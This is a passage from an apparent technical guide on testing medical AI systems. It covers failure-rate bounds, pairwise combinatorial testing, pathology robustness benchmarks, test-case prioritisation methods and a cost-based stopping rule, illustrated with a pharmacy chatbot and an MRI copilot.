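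Incident reports can update the ranking as well as the list. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a pilot in which a safety officer checked whether each apparently new problem already had an entry in the department's risk database. A chatbot team could check reports against the entries in its specification, which Xian and colleagues expect to accommodate updated risk assessments. The team would have reason to raise an entry's estimated failure rate after several matching reports, and to reconsider its severity after a serious outcome.

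Clinicians' estimates fill the remaining gaps, particularly for severity. The team should ask several clinicians separately and keep the range of their answers, because averaging estimates of 10 and 100 would hide the disagreement that reversed the ranking in the worked example.

### When an unknown failure rate justifies a test

Typing errors and non-existent drugs both score 0.04 in the worked example, but the team may know one failure rate much more precisely than the other. Suppose earlier tests put the failure rate for typing errors between 1.8% and 2.2%. The score for typing errors is then between 0.036 and 0.044, and another test would add little. If the 20% rate for non-existent drugs is a guess and the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 60%, their score could be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.12, so the team should test non-existent drugs first.

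A small test may be enough. If the chatbot handles 20 randomly chosen requests for non-existent drugs without a failure, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 14%. The score would then be at most 0.028, which is lower than the score for typing errors. Experts could judge those 20 conversations in under two hours. If several failed, the team would have found a problem to fix.

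Some of the methods above treat ignorance as a reason for caution. Mercolli and colleagues gave the lesion-finding model its high score partly because they assumed they knew nothing about its robustness, and they argue that users must assume the worst if vendors don't share their test results. Test results can lower such a score even if the model stays the same.

Uncertainty about a failure rate justifies a test only if the result could change what the team does. The test can wait if even the highest plausible failure rate would be acceptable. It can also wait if the team has already decided to replace the part of the chatbot being tested, such as the part that handles interactions. In that case, the team should save the experts' time for the new version.

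## Exhaustive and targeted testing under a limited budget

No clinical team has the budget to test every combination of conditions, so once a team has ranked its tests, it has to decide how many labelled cases each one gets.

### The cost of testing everything

Suppose the specification for an MRI copilot covers 4 scanner vendors, 5 acquisition modes, 6 types of artefact, 3 levels of artefact severity, 8 body regions and 3 image resolutions. That gives 4 × 5 × 6 × 3 × 8 × 3 = 8,640 combinations. Some never occur, because hospitals don't use every acquisition mode on every body region, but even removing half would leave 4,320.

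Each combination also needs many cases. As in the pharmacy test, a system that fails on a share p of cases has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent ones. The 95% upper limit for p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) for 95% confidence. They warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless just because a few patients had no side effects. With 10 cases and no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

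With 300 cases and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%. Testing all 8,640 combinations to that standard would take 2,592,000 judgements. At five minutes each, that is 216,000 hours, or about 120 years for one expert working 1,800 hours a year.

Even then, the results would be hard to interpret. If the copilot failed on 0.1% of cases in every combination, a tenth of the allowed rate, about 2,240 combinations would still show at least one failure by chance. If it failed on 1% of cases in every combination, about 420 combinations would show no failures.

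### Testing conditions in pairs

Software testers reduce the number of cases by covering combinations of only a few factors at a time. A *t-way combination* is a particular set of values for t factors, such as one vendor with one type of artefact (t = 2). *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) explains how to apply the idea to learned models. Testers must first divide continuous factors, such as resolution, into a few bands.

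The method needs fewer cases because each one covers many combinations. A single MRI scan has a value for all six factors, so it covers 15 of the copilot's 341 possible pairs of values. Body region and artefact type have the most values, and together they form 8 × 6 = 48 pairs. Each scan in this scheme contains only one of those 48, so a suite that covers every pair needs at least 48 scans. The same reasoning gives a minimum for larger combinations.

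| Factors combined (t) | Possible combinations | Minimum number of scans | Expert time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 8 | 40 minutes |
| 2 | 341 | 48 | 4 hours |
| 3 | 2,083 | 240 | 20 hours |
| 4 | 6,978 | 960 | 80 hours |
| 6 (all) | 8,640 | 8,640 | 720 hours |

The classic evidence that testing pairs of conditions is usually enough comes from conventional medical software. In *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, Wallace and Kuhn (2001) studied devices that manufacturers recalled because of software problems between 1983 and 1997, including insulin pumps, pacemakers and anaesthesia machines. They identified the type of fault in 342 failures, and 109 of those reports had enough detail to show what triggered the failure. Only three of the 109 failures required more than two conditions, so testing every pair of settings could have found the other 106, or 97%.

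Many of the failures were simple. On one device, users could set a carbon dioxide alarm above its upper limit without the alarm sounding, so a single test would have found the fault. A ventilator could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute, so a test had to combine both conditions to find the fault. The most complicated failure, in a pump, needed four conditions: the patient had received a demand dose, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed the pump's time, and the battery was charged.

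Wallace and Kuhn also show that the method scales well. A device with 20 inputs and 10 settings for each has 10²⁰ combinations, but one algorithm can cover every pair of input settings in 180 test cases.

The 97% figure may be too high. The other 233 reports were too vague to analyse, and many gave the cause only as "software error". Manufacturers may find complicated failures harder to explain, so these could be more common among the vague reports. If a fifth of the vague reports described failures that needed three or more conditions, the overall share of such failures would rise from 3% to about 15%. The recalled devices had caused no deaths or serious injuries, so the study doesn't show whether the most harmful failures are as simple.

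### Why one case per pair is too few for a learned model

In a conventional program, a fault that depends on two settings usually appears whenever both are present, so one test is enough to find it. Under the same pair of conditions, a learned model may fail on some scans and succeed on others. Cody and colleagues note that because a model's faults may not be reproducible, testing each combination once may be inadequate.

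For example, the copilot might miss tumours in 10% of liver scans with motion artefacts. It would then have a 90% chance of passing a test on one such scan. By the exact formula, one pass shows only that the failure rate is below 95%.

In a suite of 48 scans, each value of a factor with fewer values appears more often, but the limits on its failure rate are still loose. Each of the four vendors would appear in about 12 scans, and 12 passes would put that vendor's failure rate below 22%. Each combination of vendor and resolution would appear in about four scans, and four passes would put its failure rate below 53%. To reach a 1% limit for every pair, the team would need at least 48 × 300 = 14,400 scans, or 1,200 hours of expert time. That is 1/180 of the time needed to test everything, but still more than most teams have.

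Pairs are more useful for choosing which cases to include. Cody and colleagues trained a classifier on upright handwritten digits, tested it on rotated ones, and described every image by four features. They separated the images whose pairs of features had all occurred in the training data from those with at least one new pair. When the digits were rotated by 30 degrees, accuracy was 76% on images with no new pairs and 51% on the rest. At 45 degrees, it was 49% and 18%.

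The result depended on the choice of features. One feature was an image's position in a map of the data learned by a second neural network, and without it the researchers found no relation between missing pairs and errors. Similarly, a team that lists vendor and resolution but omits metal implants could cover every pair on its list and still miss a combination involving implants that causes errors. Handwritten digits are also much simpler than MRI scans.

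### Dividing 1,500 labels among nine entries

Suppose the pharmacy chatbot's team can collect at most 1,500 labels for its nine entries, which would take experts 125 hours. The table shows three ways to divide the labels, with the upper limit on the failure rate if the chatbot passes every case.

| Division | Drug interactions | Typing errors | Each of the other seven entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 167 cases, 1.8% | 167 cases, 1.8% | 167 cases, 1.8% |
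| Concentrated | 900 cases, 0.33% | 75 cases, 4% | 75 cases, 4% |
| Intermediate | 400 cases, 0.75% | 300 cases, 1% | 114 cases, 2.6% |

Concentrating the tests on the most dangerous failures gives much stronger evidence about them, but makes it easier to overlook the others. If the chatbot fails on 1% of cases under some other entry, 75 test cases have a 47% chance of missing the problem, compared with 19% for 167 cases.

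The concentrated division also goes further than the risk scores justify. In the worked example, drug interactions came up in 4% of conversations and had a severity weight of 100, while typing errors affected 40% and had a weight of 5. Multiplying frequency, severity weight and upper limit gives the largest risk that a clean result would leave open. With equal shares, this is 0.072 for interactions and 0.036 for typing errors. The concentrated division lowers the risk from interactions to 0.013 but raises the risk from typing errors to 0.08, so the largest remaining risk is slightly higher than with equal shares. The intermediate division leaves 0.03 for interactions and 0.02 for typing errors.

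A team that ranks by severity tiers might instead give 300 labels each to drug interactions, dose limits and requests for prescription drugs, and 100 to each of the other six entries. The limits would then be 1% for the top tier and 3% for the rest.

The limits in the table are also somewhat optimistic, for three reasons. The first is that test cases may need comparison cases, which also have to be labelled. The pharmacy test compares each altered conversation with its original and adds 100 controls, so 900 labels would cover only 400 altered conversations, and the limit for interactions would rise from 0.33% to 0.75%.

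Another is that each limit has its own 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident in all nine at once, the team could divide that 5% equally among them, which would raise each entry's limit from 1.8% to 3.1%.

The evidence for each subgroup is weaker still. Drug safety specialists apply the rule of three to age and sex groups as well as to whole trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If the chatbot's team split 167 conversations evenly among four age groups, the limit for each group would be about 7%.

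These figures all assume the chatbot makes no mistakes in the test. A single mistake in 75 cases raises the limit from 4% to about 6%.

### A broad suite and a targeted suite

Two benchmarks for medical images show what a team gains and loses by concentrating its tests. MedFM-Robust, by Cui and colleagues, covers many kinds of image damage. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* introduced PathoROB, which examines differences between medical centres in pathology images.

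| | MedFM-Robust | PathoROB |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 40 simulated perturbations at up to five severities | Real differences between 34 medical centres |
| Images | Eight imaging modalities | About 100,000 pathology patches in 28 biological classes |
| Models | Five vision-language models and two segmentation models | 20 pathology foundation models |
| Main comparison | The same image before and after a change | Images from the same centre and from different centres |
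| Main finding | Damage depends heavily on the task, the model and how developers fine-tuned it | All 20 models represent the centre as well as the biology |

#### MedFM-Robust

Twelve of the 40 perturbations, such as noise, blur and rotation, apply to any image. The other 28 imitate problems specific to one imaging modality, such as metal streaks in CT, ghosting in MRI and bubbles in endoscopy. To make severities comparable, Cui and colleagues used a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 when two images are identical. Software adjusted each perturbation until the altered image scored 0.90–0.98 at the mildest level and 0.50–0.59 at the most severe, although some perturbations could not reach the most severe level.

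Testing this broadly revealed weaknesses that a general image test would have missed, since nine of the 15 most damaging perturbations for segmentation were specific to medicine. The damage also varied by type of image. Altering brain MRI scans reduced the overlap between the predicted and true outlines by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, while altering endoscopy images reduced it by 0.050. The task mattered even more. When MedGemma, a medical model, had to mark where something was in an image, its accuracy fell from 65.4% to 22.3%.

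Scoring the suite took little work because it reused the original labels, assuming they still applied to the altered images. This assumption is weaker at the highest severities, where damage may hide a lesion completely. Alterations with equal similarity scores can also differ in clinical importance. For example, a small streak across a tumour changes little of the image but may hide the features needed for diagnosis.

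Cui and colleagues found image captions very robust, with scores falling by less than 0.02 even at high severity, but this may be due to their choice of measure. They used BLEU, which counts short runs of words shared with a reference caption, so a reversed diagnosis may barely lower the score.

MedFM-Robust could not have detected a model's reliance on the hospital's signature in a slide, because the original and perturbed versions of each image come from the same patient and hospital, and the simulated stain changes alter only colour. It also tests perturbations one at a time, so it would miss a model that handles motion and low contrast separately but fails when they occur together.

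#### PathoROB and the robustness index

PathoROB's main measure, the *robustness index*, describes how a foundation model arranges images internally. For each tissue patch, the tester finds the k patches that the model represents as most similar, and counts two kinds:

- **SO:** same biological class, other centre
- **OS:** other biological class, same centre

The index adds up the counts over all patches and ignores neighbours of any other kind:

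robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

With 600 SO neighbours and 200 OS neighbours, the index is 0.75. A score of 1 means biology always outweighs the centre in these comparisons, and 0 means the centre always outweighs biology. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* used an earlier version of the index, which divided the number of neighbours with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. That ratio can exceed 1, so scores on the two versions are not comparable. The model Phikon-v2 scored 0.74 on the earlier version and 0.47 on PathoROB in later tests by Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*.

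PathoROB's narrow focus let it trace one mechanism from the model's representation to a wrong diagnosis. BIFOLD reports that the models' features predicted the source hospital with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a model labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue.

A well-defined problem is also easier to repair. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten models to ignore differences in staining and scanning, and the average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Performance on other pathology tasks generally improved too, so the higher scores did not come from discarding useful information. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), the index rose for every model tested, and scores converged towards 0.9. This convergence makes the index less useful for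 choosing between models, and a team may learn more by using its labels to test another mechanism.

An average index can hide a serious weakness. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2 scored 0.77 on images of oesophageal cancer but only 0.02 on images of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. Even a score for a single dataset may reflect only some of its images. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) found that only 10–46% of the lymph-node patches, depending on the model, contributed to the index. Most patches did not count because their closest neighbours shared both their tissue class and their centre.

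Grisi and colleagues instead score every patch by searching further out until they find neighbours of both kinds. Their ranking of the models was very similar to the index's, so the index still works for comparing models. But the patch scores also showed that risk remained even with Virchow2, which tied for the best typical score. With that model, about 13% of the lymph-node patches were no closer to the same tissue from another centre than to different tissue from the same centre.

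PathoROB cannot detect a cancer subtype that a model misses equally at every hospital, because its index counts only neighbours that share either the class or the centre. It also can't separate the effects of staining, scanning and cutting. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) note that evaluations rarely trace a change in performance to a specific staining property. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, their paper, does this by simulating staining differences of known size.

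The effect of changing centres also depends on the clinical task. In *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*, ten models still performed well at new centres when deciding whether a slide contained a tumour, but their performance clearly dropped when sorting patches into several tissue types. PathoROB includes tests of diagnosis and case retrieval alongside the index, but a hospital with a different task would need its own test.

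#### How narrow a suite can be

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* is narrower still. Its 2,770 patches of prostate tissue come from nine slides, one from each of nine patients, all from one institution. That was enough to expose a large drop in accuracy. Classifiers built on seven foundation models graded 72–80% of patches correctly when they had trained on other patches from the same slide, but only 47–60% when the slide was new.

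Nine patients are too few to estimate how often a model will fail in a hospital, however many patches each slide provides. If a model made no errors on nine independent patients, its failure rate per patient could still be as high as 28%.

The benchmark also shows that success on one targeted test may not carry over to another. Virchow2 had the best score on the original robustness index but one of the two lowest accuracies on new prostate slides. A hospital that chose Virchow2 for its resistance to differences between centres would still have to test it on prostate grading.

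### Failures that nobody anticipated

Xian and colleagues consider it enough to test the conditions that people commonly anticipate. The argument for this is that testers can't write a test for something they haven't thought of, and that common conditions affect the most patients. A team can also repeat the same tests after every update.

Such tests can show that a system performs well under the listed conditions, but not that it rarely fails in use, because experts' lists are often incomplete, as in the hospital antibiotic analyses. Device developers have made similar omissions. Few teams would have thought to list "31 days have passed" as a condition for testing the pump. Wallace and Kuhn classed 43% of the faults in the recalled software as logic errors, and in some of these the developers had not realised that two functions would interact.

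Some targeted tests exist only because someone looked at data without a list of what to test. The idea for the robustness index came from earlier work in which researchers plotted a model's representation of tissue images and saw that the images clustered by medical centre.

A team can therefore reserve part of its budget for a random sample of real use. If the pharmacy team set aside 300 of its 1,500 labels and divided the rest equally, each of the nine entries would get about 133, and the limit for each would rise from 1.8% to 2.3%. If the 300 random conversations contained no failures, the limit on the chatbot's overall failure rate would be below 1%, including failures from causes nobody had anticipated.

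The random sample can also reveal conditions missing from the specification. If an unlisted problem causes failures in 1% of conversations, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of those failures. If experts find six failures in the sample and two match no entry in the specification, the team would add the missing conditions and estimate that about 0.7% of conversations fail for unlisted reasons, with an upper limit of about 2%.

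The sample is still too small to catch most rare failures. Only about 12 of its 300 conversations would involve drug interactions, far too few to replace the targeted test. A team that expects rare but deadly failures should therefore keep most of its labels for targeted tests.

The sample must also come from real use, which doesn't exist before launch, so a company could start with a small pilot in which a pharmacist checks every answer before the patient receives it. Some failures still won't appear in the transcript, such as an interaction with a medicine the patient never mentioned, so the team should compare the sample with prescription records where it can.

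Drug regulators face the same problem when a side effect first appears after a medicine goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance advises against estimating the side effect's frequency from voluntary reports. Companies instead apply the rule of three to the trial patients, none of whom had the side effect, although this can overstate its frequency. Similarly, if an incident report describes a new kind of failure that occurred in none of the 300 random conversations, a chatbot team could assume a rate of up to 1% until it has better data.

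### How automation changes the costs

Software can now generate many of the test cases. MedFM-Robust's perturbations need no new patients, and language models can rewrite a patient's question in hundreds of ways. Testers can also concentrate on informative cases. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes an audit in which 16 language models first answered unmodified medical exam questions, and only questions a model had answered correctly were then altered and used to test it. An error on an altered version is then more likely to come from the alteration than from missing knowledge.

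Automated grading makes much larger suites affordable. If an expert costs $100 an hour, the 2,592,000 judgements for the exhaustive MRI test would cost $21.6 million. An automated grader could make them for about $26,000, at one cent each. Both prices are illustrative, but a difference this large would let a team test all pairs, or even all three-way combinations, with hundreds of cases each.

The grader's mistakes add back some of the expert time it saves. If it wrongly flagged 2% of acceptable reports, experts would spend 4,300 hours checking about 52,000 false alarms. If it also missed a fifth of real failures, 300 cases with nothing flagged would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1.25% instead of 1%. These calculations assume that the team knows the grader's error rates, which it can learn only by having experts judge some of the same outputs.

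Generated cases are also less independent than they look. Passing 10,000 misspelt versions of one conversation about warfarin and ibuprofen would be strong evidence of robustness to misspelling, but almost no evidence about other drug interactions. For the MRI copilot, a program can add artefacts to existing scans, but it can't supply the range of patients and diseases that a new hospital would.

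For these reasons, automation helps most with conditions already in the specification. A team could let software generate and grade most of the typing-error tests, and use the labels this saves for drug interactions and the random sample. Experts should read the random sample themselves, because an automated grader that checks for listed failures may miss errors nobody has described.

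## Choosing which cases to label first, and when to stop

When experts don't have time to label every case, the team has to choose which ones they label. A hospital might have 10,000 unlabelled scans from a new scanner and enough expert time for 500. If its classifier is wrong on 5% of the scans, a random 500 will include about 25 errors, while a perfect ordering would put all 500 errors first. Real methods fall between these extremes. They help a team find failures to fix, but make it harder to estimate how often the system fails.

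### Scoring an order of tests

Software engineers rerun old tests after each change to a program, to check that the change hasn't broken anything. A large suite can take too long to run, so Rothermel and colleagues studied in 2001 how to order tests so that faults (bugs) show up early. The usual score for an order is the *average percentage of faults detected*, or APFD. For n tests and m faults, let Tᵢ be the position of the first test that reveals fault i:

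APFD = 1 − (T₁ + T₂ + … + T_m) / (n × m) + 1 / (2n)

In ordinary software, one bug can make many tests fail, and the formula counts it once. Researchers who test learned models usually count every wrong output as a separate fault, so m is simply the number of failures. Suppose a classifier is wrong on four of ten scans:

| Positions of the four failures | Calculation | APFD |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 6 | 1 − 12/40 + 1/20 | 0.75 |
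| 4, 7, 8, 10 | 1 − 29/40 + 1/20 | 0.325 |

A random order scores 0.5 on average. The highest possible score is 1 − m/(2n), which is 0.8 here. This maximum is lower for models that fail more often, and is 0.75 when half of all cases fail.

APFD scores the whole order, although a team may label only the start of it. Failures at positions 1, 2, 7 and 10 give an APFD of 0.55, and so do failures at positions 3, 4, 6 and 7. A team with time for two scans would find two failures in the first order and none in the second. *Toward Efficient Testing of Graph Neural Networks via Test Input Prioritization* (2025) therefore adds a measure that divides the number of failures found by the budget or the total number of failures, whichever is smaller. With a budget of two scans, the first order scores 1 and the second scores 0.

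Computing APFD requires a label for every case, so researchers use datasets that are already labelled. A hospital can likewise test an ordering on last year's labelled scans before trusting it on new ones.

### Ordering cases by the model's uncertainty

Most classifiers give each class a probability, and the most common way to order test cases is to start where those probabilities are most evenly spread. The *Gini score* measures the spread as 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities:

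Gini = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_C²)

The table shows invented outputs for three tissue slides that a model sorts into three grades.

| Probabilities | Gini score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67 | First |
| 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.55 | Second |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.04 | Last |

Before this score was introduced, *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (Byun, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) ordered inputs by three signals: the spread of a model's probabilities, how much its output varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off, and how unusual its internal activity was. These orderings had APFD scores from 0.749 to 0.948.

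Later researchers proposed more elaborate methods, but a replication study, *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022), found that simple scores did about as well. The study repeated its experiments on 100 separately trained models. On small colour photographs, the Gini score had an APFD of 0.709, and ordering by the top probability alone had 0.708. On handwritten digits, both scored 0.982 and took about a second, while a method that compared each image with the training data scored 0.925 and took over 17 minutes.

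With two classes, such as tumour and no tumour, the choice between the simple scores makes no difference, because the Gini score, the top probability, the gap between the two probabilities and the entropy (another measure of spread) all put the cases in the same order. In the replication, all four had identical results on film reviews that were either positive or negative.

Weiss and Tonella also found a flaw in how the Gini score's inventors tested it. The inventors used images altered by an attacker, and many attacks change an image only until a wrong class is slightly more probable than any other. The probabilities therefore stay close together, which makes the failure easy to spot. The Gini score's APFD was above 0.98 on attacked digits but 0.878 on digits with more realistic damage.

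### The 2026 methods

Newer methods are designed to catch errors that the output probabilities miss. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced DuFP, which uses the model's internal representations to see where a case falls among the training examples. It combines two scores, one of which is high when the surrounding examples support a rival class almost as strongly as the predicted one. The other is high when the predicted class has few examples nearby, even if no rival is close.

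Li and colleagues compared DuFP with 22 other methods on clean, corrupted and attacked versions of six datasets. DuFP was best in 14 of the 18 settings and second-best in the other four. The table shows the APFD of DuFP and the Gini score on two of the datasets.

| Test data | Gini score | DuFP |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing pictures, clean | 0.837 | 0.875 |
| Clothing pictures, corrupted | 0.548 | 0.559 |
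| Clothing pictures, attacked | 0.516 | 0.668 |
| Small colour photographs, clean | 0.772 | 0.788 |
| Small colour photographs, corrupted | 0.701 | 0.725 |
| Small colour photographs, attacked | 0.496 | 0.556 |

The results on corrupted clothing pictures are a concern for robustness testers, who work mainly with altered inputs. Ordering those pictures by Gini score was barely better than ordering them at random, and DuFP added little. But on corrupted photographs of house numbers, the Gini score still reached 0.878. Most of the other recent methods did no better overall than the simple scores.

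A second new method uses checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers often save during training. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, select 30 checkpoints and rank a case higher the more its predictions vary between them, with a bonus for a narrow gap between the top two classes. They divide the area under the curve of failures found by the area for a perfect order, so the best possible score is 1. On one photograph model, the method reached 0.952 and the Gini score reached 0.942. On one film review model, the difference was much larger, at 0.844 against 0.725.

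DuFP needs the training data and access to the model's internals, and the other method needs the checkpoints. A hospital usually has none of these, but a developer can try both methods. A hospital can use the top probability if the product shows it, but some products show only a label.

None of these scores applies directly to a chatbot, which writes free text instead of choosing from a list of classes. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) first runs every prompt a few times, then ranks the prompts that have not yet failed and gives the highest-ranked ones many more runs, 150 each on one benchmark. If the pharmacy chatbot omits its warfarin warning in 2% of its answers to one question, it has a 90% chance of passing five runs but only about a 5% chance of passing 150. A test oracle must judge every answer, so this approach depends on having one that is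 reliable and takes little effort to run.

### Evidence from medical data

All of these evaluations used everyday pictures, digits, general text or, in one of Byun and colleagues' experiments, a simulated aircraft. The closest medical work is on *active learning*, which chooses the cases that experts should label for training. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, for example, deals with lesions in diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. Testers face a similar problem, but they need cases that reveal failures rather than cases that improve the model through training. They also can't fairly test a model on cases it was trained on.

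*Beyond uncertainty in modern active learning for trustworthy AI* points out that outlining a tumour through a whole scan takes far more work than labelling one patch, so the number of labels is a poor measure of effort. A team should rank cases by the estimated chance of revealing a failure divided by the labelling time. If one case has a 30% chance of revealing a failure but takes 30 minutes to label, and another has a 10% chance and takes two minutes, the second would reveal five times as many failures per minute on average.

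Since direct evidence is missing, a team needs to check any ordering on its own system. It can do this with little effort by labelling a random sample first, sorting it by the model's uncertainty, and counting how many failures fall in the most uncertain third. The ordering is useful if 15 of 20 failures fall there, but no better than chance if only seven do.

### Confident errors

An uncertainty score ranks a wrong answer last if the model is confident in it. Byun and colleagues noted that a model could classify an attacked picture of an ostrich as a panda with 99% confidence. In medicine, *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks in Medical Imaging Classification* calls confident mistakes "silent failures". They may be the most dangerous kind of mistake, because a clinician who sees a high probability has less reason to check.

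Shortcuts in the training data can produce such errors. The pathology model that associated one hospital with healthy tissue may have been very confident in its wrong answer. DuFP would catch the error only if the slide looked unusual to the model, and a slide with the hospital's familiar stain might not.

The Gini score also doesn't reflect how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose a skin classifier gives one mole an 80% chance of being harmless and a 20% chance of being melanoma, and gives another a 50% chance of being each of two harmless types. Their Gini scores are 0.32 and 0.5, so the second mole would be labelled first. If missing a melanoma is 100 times as bad as confusing the harmless types, the expected harm is 0.2 × 100 = 20 for the first mole and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the second, so ordering by expected harm would put the possible melanoma first.

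That correction still relies on the model's own probabilities. If the model gives the melanoma a 0.1% chance, its expected harm is only 0.1, and the case drops down the list again. A team should therefore set aside some labels for confident outputs that would do serious harm if they were wrong, such as scans that a model calls tumour-free with more than 99% probability. If a random sample of 300 such outputs contains no errors, the error rate across all of them is probably below about 1%, by the rule of three.

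### A stopping rule based on cost

An ordering that works produces fewer and fewer failures as the experts move down the list. At some point the next label costs more than it is likely to be worth. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStop*, turn this into a rule. If a label costs c, a discovered failure is worth v, and the next case has a probability p of failing, another label is worthwhile while v × p is greater than c. The experts stop when p falls to the threshold:

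τ = c / v

If a label costs $1 and finding a failure is worth $20, labelling the next case is worthwhile only if the chance p that it is a failure is at least 0.05. AdaStop estimates p from the share of failures in the last 20 labels. It labels cases in order of Gini score and, after at least 50 labels, stops as soon as that share falls below 0.05.

Shen and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. One classifier misclassified 1,196 of 10,000 test images. AdaStop found 945 of these failures, or 79%, after 23.5% of the images were labelled. A more cautious variant stops only when the upper end of a confidence interval for the failure rate is below the threshold. It found 99.0% of the failures after 60.3% of the images were labelled.

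Which variant is better depends on how much a failure is worth. The table gives net value in units of one label's cost. The column for a value of 20 uses the results Shen and colleagues report, and the last column applies the same results to a failure worth 500 labels.

| Stopping rule | Labels | Failures found | Net value if a failure is worth 20 labels | Net value if it is worth 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
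| Recent failure rate below 5% | 2,350 | 945 | 16,600 | 470,000 |
| 50 cases in a row without a failure | 3,290 | 1,078 | 18,300 | 536,000 |
| Cautious variant | 6,030 | 1,184 | 17,600 | 586,000 |
| Label everything | 10,000 | 1,196 | 13,900 | 588,000 |

The basic rule beats labelling everything when finding a failure is worth little. When finding one is worth more than about 330 labels, labelling everything is the best of the four. At five minutes a label, 330 labels take 27.5 hours of expert time, and many hospitals would spend that long to learn about a type of error that could kill a patient.

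### Why the rule stops too early

A 20-case window is too small for thresholds up to 0.05 to differ in effect. The share of failures in 20 cases can only be a multiple of 0.05, so with any of these thresholds the rule stops after 20 cases without a failure. Shen and colleagues report that labelling stopped at the same point for all thresholds from 0.01 to 0.05. They attribute this to sharp drops in the failure rate, but the window size is enough to explain it.

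Twenty clean cases are weak evidence. At a true failure rate of 5%, a given window is clean 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.358). The rule also checks again after every label, which gives it many chances to stop by luck. If a constant share p of cases fails, the average number of labels before a clean run of 20 is:

(1 / (1 − p)²⁰ − 1) / p

This gives about 430 labels for p = 20%, four times the break-even rate, and about 100 for p = 12%, the overall failure rate on CIFAR-10. When Shen and colleagues put the images in random order, the rule did stop after about 110 of the 10,000 labels and had found almost nothing.

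The rule's main result shows the same problem. A version that stopped slightly later labelled about 410 more images and found about 76 more failures. Nearly one in five of those extra images was therefore a failure, although the basic rule had stopped because it estimated that fewer than one in 20 would be worth labelling.

A longer clean run would fix this but cost more. By the rule of three, a team needs a clean run of about 3/τ cases to check that it is time to stop, or 60 if the threshold τ is 0.05. Since τ = c/v, this run costs about 3v, as much as three failures are worth.

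### Stopping in a clinical test

AdaStop gives every failure the same value. In the pharmacy chatbot, finding wrong stock information might be worth 20 labels and finding a missed drug interaction 2,000. The stopping thresholds would then be 0.05 and 0.0005, but with a 20-case window the rule would treat the two alike. To tell them apart, the team would need runs of about 60 and 6,000 cases respectively without a failure. For the interactions, the budget of 1,500 labels would run out first. A team can still use a stopping rule for minor failures if each severity tier has its own list of cases and threshold.

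Errors in the reference labels can also create false failures. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) cites day-to-day error rates of 3–5% for radiologists, and disagreement near 25% in some tasks. If 4% of the reference labels are wrong, a perfect model will seem to fail on 4% of cases. More than half of all 20-case windows would then contain at least one false failure, and the experts would keep labelling cases even though the model had no faults.

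Labelling errors are probably most common at the top of the list. *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026) notes that people label ambiguous medical images inconsistently, and a model is likely to be uncertain about many of the same images. A second expert should therefore check each apparent failure before the team counts it. They should also check some apparent successes, because a wrong label can hide a real failure.

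Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule assumes labels arrive one at a time. A hospital is more likely to send a radiologist 100 scans and get the labels a week later. The hospital can then stop only between batches, so it has fewer chances to stop by luck.

A team searching for failures can stop whenever it likes, as long as it doesn't present stopping as proof of safety. The pharmacy test, which decides whether the system is good enough, fixes its sample of 299 altered conversations in advance so that the team can't stop after a lucky run of safe answers and report a pass. The team can stop early after an unsafe answer, because one is enough to fail the test.

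### Why a prioritised set cannot give the failure rate

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 40% of the images that AdaStop labelled were failures, but the classifier's true failure rate was 12%. This gap is expected because the ordering is designed to put likely failures first. A hospital that reported the failure rate from cases chosen this way would make a product look worse than it is, and a developer could make one look better by testing only cases where the model is confident.

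The gap also distorts comparisons between models. If a team keeps the 945 failures as a permanent test suite, the old model scores zero because the suite contains only cases it failed, so almost any other model will look like an improvement. A new model could fix half of those failures, introduce the same number of new ones elsewhere, and appear to have halved the error rate.

The simplest remedy is a separate random sample. The pharmacy team can estimate the failure rate from the 300 random conversations it set aside, and use the prioritised cases to find what to repair. It must choose the random sample without looking at the model's uncertainty, and must not replace easy cases with more interesting ones.

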